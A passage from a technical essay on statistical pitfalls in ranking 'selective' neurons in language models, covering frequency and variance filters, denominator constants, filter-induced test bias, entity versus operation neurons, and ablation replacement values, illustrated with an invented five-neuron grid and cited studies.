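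O does much worse. Its mean over the whole grid is 0.37, only slightly above its usual 0.3. If its activations follow a bell curve, they exceed 0.37 on about 98% of the target prompts, but also on about 41% of the other 90. These roughly 37 false positives reduce its accuracy to 0.63. Even E, whose activation has nothing to do with the operation, scores 0.82 for every operation because it is usually silent.

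With equal numbers of target and other prompts, the order is very different. The last column assumes that R still fires on a single target prompt.

| Neuron | 10 targets in 100 prompts | 50 targets in 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| O | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Researchers who can't balance the prompts can instead average the accuracy on target prompts and the accuracy on other prompts. In the original grid, this gives 0.50 for D, 0.55 for R, 0.79 for O and 0.83 for C. Neither balancing the prompts nor averaging the accuracies puts O above C.

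D's 0.90 also depends on its activations being exactly equal. Wang and colleagues studied RoBERTa-base, which uses GELU, so a dead neuron there would have slightly varying activations. If these were spread evenly around their mean, the rule would predict "yes" about half the time and the neuron would score about 0.5. R would still score 0.91, because its one firing raises its mean above all its other activations.

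Wang and colleagues do not list the number of examples per label in their skill-neuron tasks, so anyone using the results would need to check how balanced each binary task is. They split two tasks with three labels into binary ones, such as neutral against everything else. If the three labels are equally common, always answering "no" to "neutral" gives an accuracy of 0.67.

The labels in their Twitter task, which sorts tweets into positive, negative and neutral, seem to have been uneven. When they repeated the procedure on a model with random weights, the accuracy was 48.3%, with no measurable variation between five trials. Most likely, the classifier they built on the selected neurons always chose the most common label, which would then account for almost half of the test tweets.

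Neurons that always give the same answer are unlikely to explain the best scores on the ordinary binary tasks. The top neuron reached 91.6% accuracy on one set of film reviews and 92.0% on another. A neuron with a constant answer could match these scores only if about 92% of the reviews had the same label, and Wang and colleagues put random guessing at 50% on both tasks. They also found that adding noise to the top neurons harmed the model much more than adding it to random ones.

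## Filters applied before neurons are ranked

Most of the scores described so far can rank either R, the neuron that fires once, or C, the always-on neuron, above a real operation neuron. A filter removes such neurons whichever score is used. It measures a property of each neuron and drops those on the wrong side of a threshold.

The filter has to run before the ranking, because rarely firing neurons can otherwise take places on the final list. Suppose a researcher keeps the top 1% of the 250,880 neurons in the model that Lomeli and colleagues trained, or about 2,500, and 2,000 rarely firing neurons have a perfect score. Filtering those out after the ranking leaves only 500 neurons on the list. Filtering first would give their places to the next 2,000 neurons that pass the filter.

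### Activation frequency

Tang and colleagues combine LAPE with a filter on activation frequency:

1. Pool the activation shares from LAPE's first step, for all neurons in all languages, and find their 95th percentile.
2. Drop every neuron whose share does not exceed this threshold in at least one language.
3. Sort the rest by entropy and keep the lowest, up to 1% of all the neurons in the model.
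4. Assign each of these neurons to every language in which its share exceeds the threshold.

The paper mentions the 1% cut before it mentions the threshold, but the threshold was presumably applied first, because the final list for LLaMA-2 70B has around 23,000 neurons, a full 1% of the model's 2.29 million.

The threshold for that model was 0.515. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* reports thresholds of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, and warns that LAPE depends heavily on such settings. The rule is much stricter than it needs to be for the purpose Tang and colleagues give, which is to exclude neurons with negligible activation. It would also exclude a neuron that is active on 40% of French tokens and almost no others.

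With seven languages, between 5% and 35% of neurons can pass the filter: 5% if the same neurons exceed the threshold in every language, and 35% if each neuron exceeds it in only one. The filter therefore removes more neurons than the entropy ranking, which selects from those that remain.

A percentile cutoff can also be far too lenient. In the sparse model that Cetin and colleagues trained, about 29 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer are active on a typical token, so the average neuron is active on about 0.5% of tokens. The 95th percentile of these shares cannot be higher than about 10%, because otherwise the top 5% of neurons alone would push the average above 0.5%.

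Small samples make this worse. With ten prompts per condition, as in the invented grid, roughly 95% or more of the shares in such a model would be exactly zero. The percentile threshold could then also be zero, and R would pass by firing once. For a grid of this size, a fixed threshold, such as half the prompts in a condition, is safer than a percentile.

The script by tvkain applies the filter in two lines:

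```
valid_mask = (activation_probs > thresh).any(dim=-1)
entropy[~valid_mask] = float("inf")
```

The first line marks the neurons that exceed the threshold in at least one language. The second gives all the others an entropy of infinity, which sorts them last. Deleting those neurons would leave the rest in the same order, but it would shift the positions the script later uses to work out each neuron's layer.

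Another setting in the same script cancels the ranking. The script keeps the best 50% of all neurons, whereas Tang and colleagues keep 1%. With only two languages, English and Basque, at most 10% of neurons can pass the filter, so the script selects all of them and fills the remaining places with neurons with infinite entropy. A final check for each language, with the same threshold, removes those again. The script therefore lists every neuron that is often active in English and every neuron that is often active in Basque, regardless of entropy. A neuron that is often active in both languages appears on both lists, even if it is equally active in each.

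In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) filter neurons first and then select the 1% to 5% with the lowest entropy. In their 2026 work on underrepresented languages, Gurgurov and colleagues apply the threshold twice, once to the whole pool and once when they assign neurons to a language. The second check alone would keep inactive neurons off the final lists, but without the first, those neurons would take up places in the lowest 5%.

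*On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024) calculates LAPE for a Llama-3 model without the 1% cut or the exclusion of rarely active neurons, because it looks for broad trends. Omitting the filter is more defensible here than in a ranking, since a few odd neurons have little effect on a trend across a whole layer.

The score can also include frequency, as in Zhang and colleagues' version of LAPE. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares their score with LAPE on equal numbers of neurons. The paper measures how much worse the model's predictions get in the target language, relative to other languages, when researchers override the selected neurons.

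By this measure, the study's own method was at least 4 times as selective as LAPE in Llama-3.1-8B, but at most 1.9 times as selective as the score by Zhang and colleagues. Their score must therefore have been at least twice as selective as LAPE in that model, and the same calculation gives a factor of at least five in SmolLM3-3B. This suggests that a score that rises gradually with firing frequency can work better than a frequency threshold alone, although the study compares whole methods, so other differences between them may have contributed.

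### Minimum counts

Neuroscientists who record single cells in the human brain have the same problem with rare firing, because many of these cells are almost silent at rest. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from 993 units in eight patients with epilepsy. A unit is a single cell, or a few cells whose signals cannot be separated. The patients looked at pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings, each shown six times.

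The researchers took the median number of spikes (a cell's electrical pulses) over the six showings. They counted a unit as responding to a picture if this median was at least two and exceeded the unit's average before the pictures appeared by more than five standard deviations.

One unit fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. It averaged 0.02 spikes before the pictures appeared, and the threshold of five standard deviations above that average was only 0.82 spikes. Without a minimum spike count, a median of one spike would have passed, with a z-score of about 6. The minimum makes little difference for more active units, such as one that responded to the Sydney Opera House and averaged 2.64 spikes at rest.

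Using the median spike count also helps. With six showings, the median can reach two only if the unit fires at least twice on at least three of them. A unit that fires twenty times on one showing and never on the others has a median of zero. In the invented grid, R's best row has a mean of 0.05 but a median of 0, so using medians instead of means removes R from any score based on them.

Later studies kept or tightened the rule. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (2016) uses both conditions and adds a paired t-test between the periods before and after the picture appears. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019) requires at least one spike on more than 5 of 10 showings, an average of more than two spikes per second and a significant result on a rank test. The rule about 5 of 10 showings can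 be applied directly to prompts.

A minimum of two firings would be too low for a language model, which has far more neurons than an electrode study has units. Suppose all 250,880 neurons in a model fired at random on 1% of prompts. The table shows how many would reach each minimum in at least one row or column of the grid.

| Minimum firings in ten prompts | Neurons that pass by chance |
|---|---|
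| 1 | 159,000 |
| 2 | 19,000 |
| 3 | 570 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.1 |

Requiring five firings, or half the prompts in a condition, removes practically all rarely firing neurons. It removes fewer of the neurons that fire more often. If they all fired at random on 10% of prompts, about 8,000 would still pass, and the score would have to rank them low.

In gated models, counting how often a neuron fires also requires a firing threshold, such as some fraction of the typical absolute activation in the layer.

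### Variation and raw difference

C passes every frequency and count filter because it is active on every prompt, but its activation barely varies. Dividing a neuron's standard deviation over the grid by its absolute mean gives 0.0008 for C, 0.99 for O and 3.0 for E. A floor of 0.01 on this ratio therefore removes C and keeps the two real neurons.

This measure depends on a neuron's constant level. If all of O's activations were 50 higher, its relative variation would fall to 0.007 and the filter would drop it, even though the difference between its operations would be the same. Requiring a minimum raw difference avoids this, but the threshold must suit each layer's scale.

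*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* sets such a threshold by comparing neurons within a layer. It subtracts each neuron's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean on harmful ones, converts the difference to a z-score across all neurons in the layer, and selects neurons with a z-score above 2. It also selects any neuron with a Cohen's d above 1, although its main text describes the selected neurons as meeting both conditions.

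Suppose the differences in a layer average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table adds a sixth invented neuron, N, which is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10, and has no selectivity. Its mean for one condition is 3.2 too high by chance.

| Neuron | z-score within the layer | Cohen's d | Passes either test | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 30 | 8.5 | Yes | Yes |
| O | 7 | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
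| N | 32 | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.04 | 4.0 | Yes | No |
| R | 0.5 | 0.45 | No | No |

N wrongly passes the within-layer z-score test, and C wrongly passes the Cohen's d test. Requiring neurons to pass both tests would exclude N and C, because each fails the other test. If passing either test is enough, adding another test can lengthen the list but can't shorten it.

The safety study then multiplied the activations of its selected neurons by a factor above 1, and the model gave fewer harmful responses in several languages. At least some of the selected neurons therefore affect harmful responses. But if the set included an always-on neuron like C, the multiplication would also change its activation on harmless requests. A factor of 1.5 would add about 1.0 to C's activation on every token.

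### A larger constant in the denominator

Genetics has a real example of rankings compared with and without protection against small standard deviations. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, used microarrays, which measure thousands of genes at once, to look for genes whose activity changes when human cells receive radiation. They had 6,800 genes but only eight measurements of each, four with radiation and four without.

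With so few measurements, a gene's standard deviation is sometimes tiny, especially if the gene is barely active. Tusher and colleagues therefore added a constant to the denominator of a score much like a t-test:

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{radiation}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s_i + s_0}$$

Here $s_i$ measures the scatter of gene $i$ over repeated measurements, and $s_0$ is a constant shared by all genes. To choose $s_0$, they measured how much the scores varied among genes with similar scatter, in windows from low to high scatter. They picked the value that made this variation as even as possible across the windows, which was 3.3.

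To estimate how many of the top genes were false positives, they reassigned the radiation and control labels in 36 ways, balanced between two cell lines, and counted how many genes still passed. The false discovery rate is this number divided by the number that passed with the real labels. At three increasingly strict cut-offs, it was 35%, 24% and 18% with the constant, and 45%, 35% and 28% without it.

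Requiring a minimum change in gene activity lowered the false discovery rate further. At the strictest cut-off, 46 genes passed, of which about 8.4 were probably false. When Tusher and colleagues also required a gene's activity to rise or fall by a factor of at least 1.5, 36 genes passed, of which 4.5 were expected to be false, a rate of 12%. Ranking genes by the factor alone gave false discovery rates of 73% to 84%, because the activity of barely active genes often doubles or halves by chance. These results support requiring both a high standardised score and a sizeable change.

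The same idea works for baseline z-scores, whose epsilon is usually too small to have any effect unless the standard deviation is almost exactly zero. The table shows each neuron's score for its best condition with different constants.

| Constant | E | O | N | R | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 14 | 2.3 | 0.32 | 50,000 | 4.0 |
| 0.01 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 0.32 | 5.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 1.75 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
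| 1 | 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |

A constant of 0.01 pushes C below O, but R still ranks above O. Any constant between about 0.023 and 2.4, such as 0.1, ranks the two real neurons, E and O, first here. With 10, the constant is larger than most of the standard deviations, so the score behaves almost like the raw difference and N ranks above O.

That is a hundredfold range, so the constant's order of magnitude matters more than its exact value. But the range scales with the activations. In a layer where they are all a hundred times smaller, 0.1 would have the effect that 10 has in the table. A researcher could instead set the constant for each layer, for example to a fraction of that layer's median standard deviation, or choose it from the data as Tusher and colleagues did.

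Wilam's lower limit on the standard deviation is a similar method. It raises standard deviations below the limit to the limit and leaves the others unchanged. With a limit of 0.1, the scores of R and C would fall to 0.5 and 0.04, while E and O would keep their original scores.

Adding a constant to the denominator lowers neurons' scores without removing any neurons, so a good neuron can't be excluded for falling just below a cutoff. It also changes D's Cohen's d or Welch's t from undefined to a harmless 0. In LAPE, however, the constant gives dead neurons a perfect score.

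### When a filter biases a significance test

Testing every neuron for significance produces many false positives. With 250,880 neurons and a 5% significance level, about 12,500 would pass even if none were selective. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which makes real effects harder to detect. Filtering first reduces the number of tests, so the correction can be milder.

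Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010), in *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, show that filtering before testing can find more real effects if the filter is independent of the test. Independence here means that, among neurons with no real effect, passing the filter does not make a high test result more likely. They also show that some combinations of filter and test in earlier publications produced too many false positives.

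Among 10,000 neurons that have no selectivity and all vary equally, about 500 will pass a t-test at the 5% level by chance. If a researcher first keeps the 1,000 neurons with the largest differences between conditions, nearly all of those 500 will be among them, and about half of the tested neurons will look significant instead of the expected 5%. If the researcher keeps 1,000 neurons by a measure that ignores the conditions, such as the level of activity over all prompts, only about 50 should pass, which matches the expected rate.

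*Filtering, FDR and power* (2010) shows the same pattern in 1,000 simulated datasets with a target false discovery rate of 5%. Filtering on the size of the change between groups raised the actual rate above the target under two common multiple-testing corrections, and the excess grew as the filter removed more. Filtering on overall variance or overall signal did not.

Even a filter that ignores the conditions can work badly on the wrong scale. *Filtering for increased power for microarray data analysis* (2009) reports that filtering by the variance of the original measurements consistently increased the number of genes found. Filtering by the variance of their logarithms was harmful under two of three ways of preparing the data. Finding more genes doesn't prove that the extra ones are real.

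Some neurons fire too rarely for any test to give a significant result. *RNA-Seq workflow* (2015), a guide to analysing gene activity, recommends excluding genes with very low counts for the same reason. In the grid, a neuron that fires once has a 10% chance of firing in any given row, so R could never be significant at the 5% level in a test that only counts firings. The chance that two firings both fall in a given row is 0.9%, and the chance that five all do is about 3 in a million.

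After correcting for 250,880 tests, a neuron with six firings can be significant only if all six are in the same row, and a neuron with fewer can't be significant at all. Dropping neurons with fewer than six firings in the whole grid therefore removes none that could have passed the test. It doesn't bias the result either, because the test treats the total number of firings as fixed and measures only where they fell.

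Requiring activity on half the prompts of at least one condition can bias the later test, because the filter uses the condition labels. A neuron whose firings happen to cluster in one condition is more likely to pass the filter and to look significant afterwards. Researchers can avoid this bias by filtering on one set of prompts and testing on another. They can also shuffle the condition labels many times and repeat the filter on each shuffled version, as Tusher and colleagues did when they applied their minimum-change requirement to relabelled data.

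Quian Quiroga and colleagues kept units that responded to at least one picture, no matter which, so shuffling did not affect the filter. They then checked whether a unit separated the pictures of one person from all the others better than it separated 99 random groups of pictures from the rest.

LAPE's threshold depends on the conditions, but Tang and colleagues test the selected neurons by switching them off and measuring the effect on separate text. They don't calculate significance from the ranking, so this bias does not arise.

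### The filters in order

For a grid like the invented one, the steps could run as follows:

1. Count how often each neuron fires in every row and column. Drop it if it is active on fewer than half the prompts in all of them.
2. Divide each remaining neuron's standard deviation over the grid by its absolute mean. Drop it if the result is below 0.01.
3. Score the neurons that are left, with a constant of about 0.1 in the denominator or a value that suits the layer.
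4. Sort by score, and require a minimum raw difference from every neuron that goes on the final list.

Counting comes first because relative variation is undefined for a dead neuron. Both filters use the grid and not the baseline, since a real entity neuron may be silent throughout general text. The five original neurons fare like this:

| Neuron | Highest share of active prompts in a condition | Relative variation | Baseline z with a constant of 0.1 |
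|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0, dropped | | |
| R | 0.1, dropped | | |
| C | 1.0 | 0.0008, dropped | |
| E | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.6 |
| O | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.75 |

E now ranks first for its country, and O ranks first for its operation. The lists for the other nine operations, which have no neuron of their own, are still wrong because E ranks first in each of them. E's mean is 0.3 in every row, well above its baseline mean of 0.015, so it gets a z-score of 0.92 for every operation.

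No filter can correct this because nothing is wrong with E, so the score's numerator has to change. Subtracting the mean of the other nine rows instead of the baseline mean gives E a score of 0 for every operation and leaves O at 1.75 for its own operation. No neuron then scores above zero for the other nine operations, which is correct because none of the five neurons is selective for them.

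## What the filters remove by mistake

A simple frequency filter drops every neuron that fires on fewer than, say, 1% of general-text prompts. Among the five invented neurons, this removes D and R, as intended. It also removes E, the entity neuron, which fires on 2 of the 400 baseline prompts, or 0.5%. O and C pass because they are active on every prompt. The filter therefore leaves an operation neuron but no entity neuron, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has neurons for operations but not for entities.

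### Why entity neurons fail more often

Suppose a share $\pi$ of all prompts involve the condition a neuron is selective for. The neuron fires on a share $r$ of those prompts and a share $s$ of the others. Its activation frequency is then

$$f = \pi r + (1-\pi)s$$

A perfectly selective neuron has $r = 1$ and $s = 0$, so its firing frequency $f$ equals $\pi$, the frequency of its condition. A minimum-frequency cut-off therefore removes the neuron whenever its condition is rarer than the cut-off.

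Entities are usually rarer than operations because one operation applies to many entities. Suppose a tenth of all sentences state a fact, and every fact pairs one of 10 equally common operations with one of 10,000 equally common entities. Each operation then occurs in 1% of sentences and each entity in 0.001%. A filter that removes neurons firing on fewer than 0.1% of sentences would keep every perfectly selective operation neuron and remove every perfectly selective entity neuron.

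In real text, some entities come up more often than some operations. The United States, for example, surely comes up more often than the question of which constellation a star belongs to, so the filter will remove some operation neurons too. But it will remove more entity neurons, and the ones it keeps will mostly be for famous entities. If the filter counts tokens, a 1% cut-off is extremely strict, since only about ten English words are that common.

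Lowering the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. A neuron that fires at random on 0.5% of all prompts has the same activation frequency as E, and a larger sample would only measure that frequency more precisely. R never fires on the baseline, so a filter that requires at least one firing in 400 prompts would keep E and drop R, but only by luck. If R fires on one prompt in a thousand, it has a 33% chance of passing this filter on a new baseline, and E has a 13% chance of failing it.

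### Token detectors in OPT

Rare firing can be a sign of real selectivity. Voita and colleagues found thousands of neurons in OPT that fire on only a few tokens, and on those tokens nearly every time. They identified these token detectors in three steps, using over 5 million tokens of text:

1. Pick the neurons for which one to five different tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. Of those tokens, keep the ones that activate the neuron at least 95% of the time they occur.
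3. Count the neuron as a token detector if the remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2% of its neurons. Each detector usually responds to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Other detectors respond to "title", to "school" or to "he" and "him". The word "school" and its variants make up far less than 1% of ordinary text, so a filter that removes neurons firing on less than 1% of tokens would remove the "school" detector even though it is almost perfectly selective.

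The detectors' output weights suggest that these neurons do something useful. Voita and colleagues compared the weights with the model's vocabulary to see which next tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. The "weather" neuron makes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word, more likely and "weather" itself less likely. Over 80% of the detectors make the tokens that trigger them less likely, whereas we would expect about half to do so if the output weights were unrelated to the triggers. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons help remove information about the current token from the residual stream.

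The three steps don't include a minimum number of firings. A neuron that fires once in 5 million tokens, on a token that occurs only once, would pass all three, so a few of the 5,351 could be accidents like R. The 80% figure makes it unlikely that most of them are accidents. Token detectors are not quite entity neurons, since a neuron for the token "Obama" would not fire on "the 44th president".

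### Where selective neurons seem to be

The token detectors are in the first half of the network, which also contains all the dead neurons. Ranking without a filter can therefore make early layers look more selective than they are, and a careless filter can make them look less selective. The invented counts below assume that the first half of a model has 40 real selective neurons, 30 of which fire rarely, and the second half has 35, 5 of which fire rarely. Another 100 neurons in the first half and 10 in the second get high scores by accident because they fire rarely.

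| Neurons counted | First half | Second half | Share in first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real selective neurons | 40 | 35 | 53% |
| All high scores, no filter | 140 | 45 | 76% |
| High scores after a frequency filter | 10 | 30 | 25% |

Activation frequency also varies between layers for reasons that may be unrelated to selectivity. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that gate values in Llama-3.1-8B are positive for an average of 38% of tokens in the first layer, 16% in the 18th and 48% in the last. A single threshold for the whole model, like the one in LAPE, probably favours the first and last layers. Setting a threshold for each layer would avoid this.

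Even with an identical filter, the layer profile of neurons for one set of conditions may not hold for another. Gurgurov and colleagues found that neurons specific to one of 21 human languages were concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of Llama-3.1-8B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applies LAPE with the same percentile threshold to the same model and to CodeLlama, but compares English with 11 programming languages. The neurons selected in that comparison were mostly in the bottom layers.

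### Neurons that respond with low values

A filter that counts only positive values can also remove neurons that respond to a condition by becoming less active. The distribution-aware study found English-specific neurons in three models, and 63% to 72% of them had a negative average gate value on English text. Their values tended to be higher on other languages. A filter that requires frequent positive values on English would drop many of them.

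Neurons with negative average activations appear to have a function. The researchers tried to make Llama-3.1-8B switch from English to other languages by changing the activations of its English neurons and of the other language's neurons. The model switched to the intended language 75% of the time when they changed the English neurons whose average activation was negative, but only 15% of the time when they changed those whose average was positive.

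A filter could count how often a neuron's full activation, after multiplication by the input factor, is far from its usual value in either direction. Counting how often the full activation is positive would not help. The distribution-aware study found that the average neuron's full activation is positive on almost exactly 50% of tokens in every layer.

### Measuring frequency where the entity appears

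E and R differ in $r$, the share of prompts about the entity on which the neuron fires, so requiring activity on half the prompts in a condition keeps E and drops R. Such a filter needs prompts about each entity and activations measured at the right token. Yona and colleagues use their baseline only for means and standard deviations. It would be unsuitable for this filter because it covers only the last token of each prompt, so a neuron that fires only on "Eiffel Tower" would seem inactive on a prompt that names the tower earlier.

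The extra prompts are easy to generate for well-known entities. Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes for prompts like "The origin of Paris", which would give 20,000 short prompts for their 200 entities. They used only two per entity, which would be too few for a frequency filter. If a model's 250,880 neurons each fired at random on 1% of prompts, about 25 would fire on both prompts for an entity. With three prompts, the expected number would fall to 0.25.

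Taking each neuron's highest frequency over all conditions can keep entity neurons that the filter would otherwise remove, and it needs no further data. But a neuron is more likely to pass by chance when there are more conditions. For a neuron that fires at random on 10% of prompts, the chance of reaching five firings out of ten in at least one condition rises from about 3% in the grid to 28% with 200 entities. Requiring six firings instead of five lowers the chance with 200 entities to about 3%.

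A researcher can also test the selected neurons on new prompts about the same entity. Suppose the test adds five prompts per entity and a neuron must fire on at least three. A neuron that fires on 10% of prompts about the entity has a 0.9% chance of passing, while one that fires on 90% has a 99.1% chance. Changing the form of the name makes the test stricter. When Yona and colleagues used misspellings, acronyms and other languages in four non-Qwen models, the top neuron stayed the same for only 30% to 50% of the altered names. Requiring the same top neuron each time would therefore reject many candidates, including some that may be selective for only one spelling of the name.

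Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested whether sparse autoencoder latents fire again on similar texts. They gave a language model 15 texts that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and measured how many of these also activated the latent. Of 1,347 latents that seemed easy to interpret, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts. Poorly matched texts are probably not the main reason, since people rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples.

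Among all 2,061 latents in the test, the correlation between this reliability and activation frequency was only −0.06, so frequency was almost useless for predicting which latents would fire again on similar text. Tian and colleagues required at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, so the result does not cover the rarest latents. They acknowledge that this favours common latents, even though the threshold is more than a thousand times lower than 1%. Testing every neuron in a model with 250,880 neurons would take about 2.5 million new texts, so their method is better suited to a shortlist.

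### Oversampling rare entities

A name that occurs once in a million tokens appears about ten times in 10 million tokens of general text, but ten short prompts about it take only about 100 tokens. The invented grid already oversamples this way, since E's country appears in 10% of its prompts but only 0.5% of the baseline. Gurgurov and colleagues do something similar with languages, using up to 500 megabytes of text for each, from English to Tibetan, although only about 5% of Llama-3.1's training text was not in English.

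After oversampling, how often a neuron fires overall depends on which prompts the researcher chose. If the grid had 100 countries instead of 10, E would fire on 1% of the prompts instead of 10%, even though the neuron was the same. A filter should therefore still use the firing frequency within each condition.

Very obscure entities are harder to study because real text about them may be scarce and the model may not know them. *Distributed Specialization* (2025), which looks for neurons that affect the prediction of rare tokens, leaves out the rarest tokens because they behaved inconsistently. Yona and colleagues studied only popular entities. Neither result shows how many neurons respond to obscure people or places, and these are the neurons a frequency filter is most likely to remove.

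### How the selected neurons change with the threshold

Reporting results at several thresholds needs no new prompts, because researchers can reuse the stored activations. The changes can be large. Gurgurov and colleagues selected between 1% and 5% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by LAPE:

| Language | Neurons at 1% | Neurons at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 151 |
| Chinese | 681 | 2,286 |
| Maltese | 617 | 5,043 |

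Chinese has slightly more dedicated neurons than Maltese at a 1% cut-off, but Maltese has more than twice as many at 5%. Which language has more therefore depends on the cut-off, and the same could easily happen with operations and entities.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* selects about 400 neurons for every language. This makes the effects of removing them easier to compare, but it can't show whether one language has more neurons of its own than another. It also selects about 400 neurons for a language that has few or none of its own.

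Selecting more neurons tends to make the selection less specific to a language or task. In the distribution-aware study, it made the damage from changing those neurons less specific to the target language. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares neurons for different tasks at cut-offs of 0.05%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%. At wider cut-offs, unrelated tasks had more selected neurons in common, which weakened the contrast between related and unrelated tasks. Part of this increase is due to chance. If two tasks each select 5% of neurons at random, the neurons on both lists make up about 2.6% of those on either list, compared with 0.025% at a cut-off of 0.05%.

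A broader selection can work better, though. Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer in a chosen language by switching off the neurons for the language of the question and boosting those for the chosen one. This worked 42% of the time with the top 1% of neurons and 55% with the top 5%, so at least some of the extra neurons were useful.

Small samples make the selection unstable even when the threshold stays the same. *RACE* (2026) compares neurons selected with different numbers of programming problems. The top 1% of feed-forward neurons selected with 10 problems overlapped roughly 73% with the top 1% selected with all 378. With 100 problems, the overlap was about 90%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the smaller sets were part of the full set. An invented grid with ten prompts per condition would probably make the selection unstable too.

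The score itself can also create a difference between conditions. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for English and Chinese neurons in 17 models. With a score based on gradients and activations, removing the English neurons significantly harmed English in only 5 models, while the Chinese neurons were much easier to find. When the researchers used a score based on activation size on 9 models, both languages had significant results in 7, and the apparent advantage of Chinese disappeared.

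None of these studies varies a frequency cut-off and counts how many operation and entity neurons remain. Such a count would be easy to add to a ranking of both kinds. If the proportion of operation neurons rises steadily as the cut-off tightens, the filter probably causes at least part of their apparent dominance.

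## Testing whether top-ranked neurons matter

Even after filtering, a high selectivity score is not evidence that a neuron affects the model's output. A neuron could respond only to one country and still have almost no effect on what the model writes about that country. Ablation tests the effect directly by replacing the neuron's activation with another value and measuring how the model's output changes.

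### What ablation does to the five neurons

Researchers usually replace an activation with zero or with the neuron's mean on general text. The table shows how much each method would change the five invented neurons on the 100 prompts of the grid.

| Neuron | Change when set to zero | Change when set to baseline mean |
|---|---|---|
| D (dead) | None | None |
| R (fires rarely) | −0.5 on one prompt | −0.5 on one prompt |
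| C (always on) | About −2.0 on all 100 prompts | −0.004 on ten prompts, about 0 on the rest |
| E (entity neuron) | −3 on ten prompts | −2.985 on ten prompts, +0.015 on the rest |
| O (operation neuron) | −1.0 on ten prompts, −0.3 on the rest | −0.7 on ten prompts, 0 on average on the rest |

Ablating D can't change the output, and ablating R can matter on one prompt at most.

Setting C to zero can mislead, because it removes the same contribution from every token. The rest of the model was trained with that contribution in place, much like a fixed bias, so removing it may damage predictions of every kind. A researcher who checks only the prompts for C's operation would see the damage and might conclude that C is an operation neuron. Checking the other nine operations would reveal damage there too. Setting C to its mean avoids the problem because it changes almost nothing.

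The mean should come from general text. E's country appears in a tenth of the grid, so E's mean there is 0.3, and setting E to that value would make it slightly active on prompts about the other nine countries. E's effect, however, has to be measured on prompts about its own country. E fires on only 0.5% of general prompts, so even if ablating it raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 2 on the prompts where it fires, the average over general text would rise by only 0.01.

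Ablating many neurons together gives little evidence about any one of them. If 10 of the top 100 neurons matter and the other 90 are like R, ablating all 100 does about as much damage as ablating the 10, so the whole list looks valid. A lack of damage is also inconclusive, because other neurons may perform the same function.

### Choosing the replacement value

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four replacements for a neuron's activation: zero, its mean, its value on an unrelated random input (resampling), and its most common value (peak ablation). They ablated a random half of the neurons in the attention layers of several models. In Mistral 7B, next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with the mean and 48% with zero. With resampling, it fell to between 18% and 27%, depending on the kind of random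 input.

The first three results are close because most of these neurons have activations spread around zero, so their mean and most common value are also near zero. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about neurons like C, and it did not include feed-forward neurons. Pochinkov and colleagues still offer a useful explanation of the damage. They propose that ablation harms a model both by removing the information a neuron carries and by putting later layers in a state they don't normally encounter. Setting C to zero would cause almost only the second kind of harm.

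Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can also do far more damage than replacing it with zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tested both on neurons selected for individual languages in Llama-3.1-8B. The mean was each neuron's average activation on the other languages, rather than on all text. The last two columns show how much the loss rose on the language the neurons were selected for.

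| Language | Neurons | Set to zero | Set to mean of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 780 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 616 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 199 | 0.881 | 1.662 |

For English, setting the neurons to zero raised perplexity by about 1%, while the other replacement multiplied it by 4.3. The English neurons' gate values average 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on other languages. Zero is close to their normal value on English, so a researcher who tried only zero would have concluded that the neurons don't matter.

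To test whether shifting any neurons this far would cause as much damage, the distribution-aware study shifted the same number of random neurons in each layer by the same number of standard deviations. The loss rose by an average of 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons, so the damage depended mostly on which neurons were shifted.

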